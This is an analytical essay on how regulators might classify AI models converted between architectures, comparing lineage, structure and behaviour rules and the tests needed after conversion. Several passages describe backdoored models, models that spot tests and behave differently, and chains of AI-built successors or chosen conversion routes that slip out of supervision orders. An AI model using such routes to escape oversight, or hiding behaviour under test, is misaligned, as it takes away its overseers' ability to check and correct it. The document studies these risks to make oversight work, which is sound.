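Researchers also oversee models by examining their internal activations, mostly with methods they developed on transformers. Barez and colleagues point out that this work leaves basic questions unanswered for Mamba and other recurrent models, such as how they store information in their states and how to trace a cause through successive updates.

Methods that examine the token mixer need the most adaptation. Mamba has no attention scores, so *LaTIM* (2025) reconstructs each token's contribution. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites Mamba's layers as attention, but this produces about a thousand times as many attention grids as a transformer has.

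Methods that examine the vectors passing between layers carry over more easily. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three on recurrent models and found that most worked: steering vectors, simple classifiers that look for knowledge missing from a model's output, and the *tuned lens*, which turns a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If the parts of a model are connected by linear operations, the model has to represent information as fixed directions in its activations, and many of these methods look for such directions. The converted Qwen3-8B keeps its parent's connections between layers, so it should represent information this way too.

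*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that retrieval in hybrid models depends entirely on the softmax layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) also finds that these layers look up the information, but that the linear layers help build the query. Examining only the nine softmax layers of the converted Qwen3-8B might therefore show an inspector what the model retrieved without explaining why.

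Even standard transformers differ in structure in ways that matter here. Many now divide each feed-forward block into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. Researchers often trace causes by changing an activation and observing the result, but Barez and colleagues note that such a change can also alter which experts later layers use. This makes the direct effect of the change hard to separate from the effect of using different experts.

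The first premise is therefore true of some tools and some parts of a model. An authority that approved the original model after studying its attention scores would need new evidence after conversion. An authority that relied on the vectors between layers might only need to check that its method still worked.

### Inspecting an architecture

Anyone who can download a model can read its code and check the sizes of its weight matrices, but a lineage test also requires a suspected ancestor.

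This advantage is smaller when only the developer has access to the model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could verify a company's claims without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The evaluators would then be relying on what employees tell them instead of on records.

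Special hardware could reduce the need for trust. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. The processor could certify that a training run did or didn't use a certain architecture, without revealing other details. Opening the case would permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years and are unsure whether the cases could withstand attack by a government.

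The same chips would help lineage rules at least as much. Each would issue a "receipt" for its part of the computation, and a regulator could follow the receipts back to the random weights that training started from. In the running case, the receipts would go back only as far as the parent, Qwen3-8B, because Alibaba didn't train it on such chips. They could confirm the converted model's architecture and the conversion, but not the parent's training.

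US law may also treat the two kinds of rule differently. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. A law restricting the publication of certain architectures might therefore be harder to defend in court than one restricting the release of weights. The law on software as speech is unsettled, however, and Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval schemes for AI models in general.

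### Two identical models

The premise that like models should be treated alike seems hard to deny, and an extreme case supports it. Suppose two files contain bit-for-bit identical copies of a 36-layer hybrid. A builder made the first by converting a vetted transformer, and an unknown party trained the second from random weights. This would never happen by chance, but the two models would produce exactly the same outputs under the same conditions. A lineage rule would approve the first and reject the second, even though swapping the files would be undetectable and would make nobody less safe.

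A defender of lineage can reply that a model's history is evidence about behaviour nobody has tested. This is a good reply when two models have the same architecture and test scores but different weights. The unknown party might have planted a backdoor that the tests missed. If the authority estimates a 1% chance of a backdoor in the converted model and a 10% chance in the other, it is reasonable to treat them differently.

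The reply fails once the authority knows that the files are identical. Any backdoor in one is also in the other, so the authority must combine what it knows about both histories into a single estimate for both models. The reply is also weak when the authority has already tested the relevant behaviour thoroughly, or when it can't trust the account of the model's history.

A model's history can still matter for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. For example, a licence can apply to one of two identical models and not the other because of where each came from. This might justify classifying models by lineage for ownership or attribution, but not for safety.

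The EU has had a similar dispute over whether a gene-edited crop's legal status should depend on the process that produced it or on the plant itself. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms applies to crops made with newer gene-editing techniques, but exempts those that breeders mutate with older methods, such as radiation, that have a long safety record. The law could therefore regulate a mutation in one plant and exempt the same mutation in another, depending on how each was made. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move towards judging the plant itself. Edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would escape most of the rules, unless the edit made them tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Once a plant had qualified,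 its offspring wouldn't need another check, so even this approach relies partly on lineage. The new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so the old ones still govern gene-edited crops in December 2026.

However, the identical files show only that models with the same architecture *and* the same weights should have the same status. This doesn't prove that a structure rule is right, because such a rule ignores the weights. It would also treat a trained model like one with random weights that produces gibberish. Mark and Scher suggest aircraft certification as one precedent for approving AI. US regulators approve a design, and the manufacturer can then get permission to build duplicates. This works because an aircraft's design determines most of how it flies, whereas an AI model's architecture doesn't determine its weights. If the approved design included the weights, only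 exact copies would qualify, so the converted Qwen3-8B wouldn't.

### Judging by behaviour

A behaviour rule avoids this problem because it depends directly on what a model does. It gives the identical models the same status, and it can distinguish a good conversion from a bad one. It can also reflect improvements that leave ancestry and architecture unchanged. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

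The weakness of a behaviour rule is that tests sample only some of a model's behaviour. If a model passes all of $n$ randomly chosen tests, the authority can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.1%, so a model that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail on up to a thousand of them.

Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use. The model with the 2024 backdoor would pass any number of tests that give the year as 2023. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may detect a test and behave differently during it. Two models can also give the same answers by different methods, one of which may fail in unfamiliar situations.

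An authority can examine a model's internals as well as its answers. In follow-up work on the backdoored models, simple classifiers applied to their activations predicted whether the backdoor would activate, with an AUROC above 0.99. But this requires access to the internals and a method that suits the model's architecture. The authority also has to know what to look for, and the model's training history is often the best place to find out.

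## Successors designed by AI: hard cases and combined rules

In the running example, an AI system converts a vetted transformer into its own successor. A system with more freedom could also invent a token mixer, train a student from scratch or merge several models, then compare the results and choose one. AI systems already do part of this work, so an authority may have to classify successors that no person designed.

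### Token mixers designed by AI systems

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a program in which language models propose new linear-attention layers, write the code, train small models with it and analyse the results. It started from DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 designs at a larger size, counted 105 as improvements on the best existing ones, and then trained five of these with 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba-2. The gain was small for about 20,000 GPU-hours of computing, but no person proposed the design.

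In *ASI-Evolve*, which describes the group's later system, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) report the same architecture results. They also used language models to design ways of cleaning training data and new algorithms for reinforcement learning. The cleaned data raised average test scores by almost four points. Neither kind of change would affect how a structure rule classifies a model, because the finished model can have exactly the same layers.

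*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a team of 16 agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had instructions based on a different scientific field, such as adaptive filtering. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent relative of Gated DeltaNet. Two reviewers checked the proposal, and another agent wrote the code for a 150-million-parameter model. The team trained and tested 63 candidates.

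The best was Context-First DeltaNet, which stores a single vector alongside the usual grid of numbers. The layer predicts each new value from both. It corrects the vector first, then uses the grid to fit the remaining error. With 1.3 billion parameters and the same training compute, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, though sometimes narrowly (67.3% against 66.9% on synthetic retrieval). People had chosen the problem, the starting design and the scoring system, and the agents could change only the token mixer.

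OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI figures published in November and reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Running a published conversion method is fairly well defined, so it is probably easier to automate than inventing a new architecture.

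### Eight successors under three rules

Suppose the authority has approved one transformer, Qwen3-8B, and a builder proposes eight successors. In the table below, the lineage rule extends the approval to any model built from a copy of Qwen3-8B's weights or deliberately trained on its outputs. The structure rule requires softmax attention over the whole text in every layer. The behaviour rule requires test results close to the original's, so the last column gives only likely outcomes.

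| Successor | Lineage | Structure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Yes | Yes | Usually, but fine-tuning can change conduct |
| Converted Qwen3-8B, 9 of 36 layers softmax | Yes | No, unless a quarter is enough | Depends on the conversion |
| Fully linear model with copied feed-forward blocks | Yes | No | Probably not, because recall suffers |
| Fresh state-space student of the transformer | Yes, but not if only copied weights count | No | Unlikely without long training |
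| Fresh transformer student of an unvetted state-space model | No | Yes | Depends on the teacher |
| Transformer converted to linear attention and back | Yes | Yes | Depends on two rounds of retraining |
| Merge of the transformer with an unvetted one of the same design | Yes, unless every parent must be vetted | Yes | Depends on the other parent |
| New AI-designed mixer, trained from random weights on web text | No | No | Depends on the training |

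The two rules give opposite results for the two fresh students. The lineage rule approves the state-space student, which has an unvetted mixer and none of the transformer's weights. The structure rule approves the transformer student, which learned its conduct from a model nobody examined. Both approvals rest on weak evidence, but the second seems worse if the authority cares about conduct.

Suppose the authority orders supervision of the state-space teacher because it gives advice on making weapons. A lineage rule would extend the order to the transformer student, but a structure rule would exempt the student, even if it had learned the advice word for word.

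Experiments on trait transfer give little reason to exempt either student. Tang and colleagues found that a preference can pass between two models much more strongly in one direction than in the other. Their models were all transformers, but the result suggests that testing a transformer as the teacher of a state-space model wouldn't show what happens when the state-space model is the teacher. Exempting students that learned from only a little text would also be risky. When teacher and student came from the same model, a few hundred different passages, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 passages did.

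A model converted to linear attention and back would keep its approval under both rules, because it would again be an ordinary transformer. Bick and colleagues' experiment, in which Phi-1.5 recovered its average score after they reset its attention layers, suggests that converting back is feasible. The restored model might differ in design from the original. HALO expands Qwen3-8B's eight sets of keys and values per layer to 32, and if the builder kept all 32 after restoring the softmax, the KV cache would be four times as large. Even then, both rules would approve the model. But the builder would have retrained it twice, and each retraining could have weakened its refusals.

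For the merged model, the lineage rule needs different wording for approvals and restrictions. The model should inherit an approval only if every parent has it, but a supervision order if any parent is under one, because a single unvetted parent can contribute something dangerous. This is simple to apply to a merge of two known models, but much harder for models trained on web text.

GPT-6 Astra agents designed Context-First DeltaNet, the last model in the table, but Liu and colleagues trained it from random weights on a public collection of web pages. It therefore doesn't descend from Astra by either weight ancestry or output ancestry. Neither an approval of Astra nor an order to supervise Astra's descendants would cover it.

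This seems reasonable for a token mixer that people can read and test. It is less reasonable if the designer also chooses the training data and the learning algorithm, since it could then shape the successor's conduct without supplying any weights or text. An authority could count this influence as a third kind of descent, *design ancestry*. Some of the necessary records already exist. ASI-ARCH, for example, keeps a family tree in which each new design modifies one of the ten best so far.

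### A chain of small changes

A system that builds its own successor may produce one that does the same. Suppose the lineage rule requires a model to keep at least 50% of the vetted model's weights, and each generation keeps 80% of its parent's. A copied weight counts as kept even if later training changes it.

If each generation replaces a random 20% of the weights, generation $n$ keeps $0.8^n$ of the original weights. The share can be higher or lower, depending on which weights the builder replaces.

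| Generation | Random weights replaced | Same part replaced each time | Original weights replaced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% | 20% |

Every generation in the table shares 80% of its weights with its parent, so each passes a 50% test against its parent. If the builder replaces weights at random, the fourth generation keeps only 41% of the original model's weights and fails the same test against the original. If the builder replaces original weights first, the third generation already fails, and a fifth would have none of the original weights while still sharing 80% with its parent.

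The authority therefore has to choose the reference model before anyone builds the chain. Otherwise the builder could choose whichever ancestor gives the better result. In the random case, generation 4 holds 51% of generation 1's weights and 41% of the original's. A builder who wants to keep an approval would name generation 1 as the reference and pass, while one who wants to escape a supervision order would name the original.

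Always comparing models with the original is strict for approvals but lenient for supervision orders, since the fourth generation would lose both. Comparing each model with its parent has the reverse effect, and an order would then last as long as the chain did. An authority could compare with the original for approvals, and end a supervision order only after an examination shows that the dangerous property is gone. If the authority fully examines generation 3, that model can become the new reference for later ones.

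Behaviour can drift in the same way, and small changes are harder to detect than large ones. Suppose the original refuses 98% of dangerous requests and each generation refuses one percentage point fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 98% to 97%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the authority would need about 3,800 test requests for each model. By generation 4 the refusal rate is 94%, and the authority would need only about 370 requests for each model to detect the difference from the original. Comparing each generation with a fixed reference, rather than with the previous generation, is therefore stricter and takes fewer test requests.

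The chain could also produce new generations faster than the authority can act. If each generation took as long to convert as the running case, about 27 hours on 16 chips, the fourth would be ready in under five days.

### Choosing a route by its label

A designer that knows the rule can often get a favourable label without hiding anything. Suppose a transformer is under a supervision order, and the lineage rule counts only copied weights. The designer can train a fresh student on the transformer's answers, disclose the whole process, and get a model that isn't under the order. If the transformer is approved instead, the designer can convert it and keep the approval.

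Training the fresh student would take about 150 times as much compute as the conversion, even if it needed only 1% as much text as Qwen3-8B's original training. A designer can therefore escape a weight-only rule, but only by using far more compute. If the rule also counts deliberate imitation, the designer can't escape it this way.

Searching for a design that qualifies under a structure rule can take little compute. *DASH* (2026) describes a method for choosing which layers of a hybrid keep softmax attention, and tests it on a 3-billion-parameter transformer. The search takes minutes on one GPU. A designer could limit such a search to layouts that meet the authority's minimum share.

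A list of approved mixers would also influence which mixer a designer chooses. Hartl and colleagues converted the same transformer with different linear mixers and tested the results on four programming benchmarks. The original averaged 82.6%, the version with a mixer from the xLSTM family 76.8%, and the version with Gated DeltaNet 75.5%. If only Gated DeltaNet were on the list, a designer could avoid a review by using it instead of the xLSTM mixer and accepting a score 1.3 points lower.

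The choice of mixer also affects how many weights a model can inherit. Both of these mixers can start from the transformer's query, key and value matrices, but another kind of xLSTM layer has no equivalent matrices. Mamba-2 matches only partly because some of its gate parameters don't correspond directly to attention weights. A designer could therefore raise or lower a model's measured ancestry through an ordinary engineering decision.

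A behaviour rule gives the designer a reason to improve whatever the authority measures. The results can then be misleading even when nobody intends it, as Liu and colleagues' search shows. Context-First DeltaNet scored 50.0% against Gated DeltaNet-2's 28.9% on the quick retrieval test that guided the search, but only 29.8% against 25.8% on the full test at the same model size. The five designs from ASI-ARCH gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search, but only 0.29 on new ones. An authority should therefore withhold some of its tests from the designer.

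The designer may also neglect what the authority doesn't measure. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on how well they predicted text, the winner did worse at retrieval (26.7%) than the design from the broader search (29.8%). Similarly, a search that scores models on exam results but not on refusals could select one with weaker refusals.

Restrictions on one class of model can also shift work to another without anyone evading them. In August 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run Astra models in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Use for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This covers only one week at one company, and OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution.

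The rule can affect a designer's work even if the designer doesn't know the rule. ASI-ARCH builds on its most successful earlier designs, and about 78% of the best designs it found after experiment 900 had parents from before that experiment. If a company discarded every model that needed a long review, most of the parents of later designs would be designs that had avoided one.

### Combining the rules

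The simplest combination is to require approval under both the lineage rule and the structure rule. If every parent must be vetted, only two of the eight successors pass: the fine-tuned copy and the model converted away and back. This burdens people who convert models for ordinary reasons, though the authority could reduce the burden by approving common hybrids as a type. The combined rule would still miss harmful fine-tuning and any damage from converting a model away and back, because neither changes the model's ancestry or final design.

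The authority could instead review any successor that raises a concern under either rule. This affects the same six successors, since any model without both approvals lacks at least one. But they could still pass the review, so a well-converted model isn't permanently excluded. The authority could also add other triggers for review, such as a restricted ancestor or a large change in test results.

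The main drawback is the number of reviews. ASI-ARCH alone produced 105 promising designs, and reviewing all of them would be wasteful because Xu and colleagues scaled up only five. A review could wait until someone wants to deploy a model or use it to build the next one. Even then, most reviews might be of minor improvements like those found so far.

Each new architecture is still worth examining. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that another such advance could arrive with little warning. Inspectors under their draft treaty would treat the use of a novel method as evidence of prohibited research.

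A third approach requires a limited new examination after each conversion, whatever label the finished model has. The authority would list the events that count in advance: replacing a token mixer, merging models, or training on another model's outputs. The converted Qwen3-8B would need one examination. The model converted away and back would need two, though one examination of the final model would probably be enough if the builder never used or released the intermediate version.

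This approach suits conversion better than the other two because it preserves evidence that still applies. For example, the authority could reuse its review of the original's training data and examine only the text added during conversion. But the approach would miss harmful fine-tuning unless that was also on the list, and it depends on builders reporting each event. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some aren't ready to use. A review of training code would be especially useful here, since the code shows which layers the builder replaced and which model was the teacher.

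### Tests after a conversion

Conversion damages some abilities and leaves others intact, so repeating a few of the original model's exams wouldn't be enough. The new examination would need at least the following tests.

| Test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Written answers, as well as ranked ones | QRWKV6 ranked answers almost as well as its parent but wrote much worse ones |
| Dangerous knowledge, before and after a short repair | Bao's model regained much of its lost exam score after brief training |
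| Refusals, compared with the parent and a control | Direct evidence on whether refusals survive conversion is scarce |
| Very long texts | A converted model can outperform its parent at these lengths |
| Known backdoors and unwanted traits of the parent and any other teacher | Copied weights and imitation can both pass these on |
| Monitoring tools and opaque serial depth | Some tools depend on attention scores, and some mixers allow more unwritten reasoning |
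| Comparison of weights with the declared parent | Bao's first attempt to copy weights failed unnoticed |

The control for the refusal test is the original transformer retrained on the same text. Training it would cost about as much as the conversion. That is affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the authority might require the control only when refusals have dropped.

Some of these tests will become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a parent and its successor both score close to the maximum, the authority can't tell whether the successor is much better at building further successors.

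For a chain of successors, the authority could therefore add two conditions. First, a limited examination would be enough only while a model's weights and test results remained close to those of the last fully examined model. Second, no successor could build another until it had passed its own examination. This second condition would slow down a four-generation chain that might otherwise take less than a week, but without it the authority could still be testing the first generation when the fourth was already in use.
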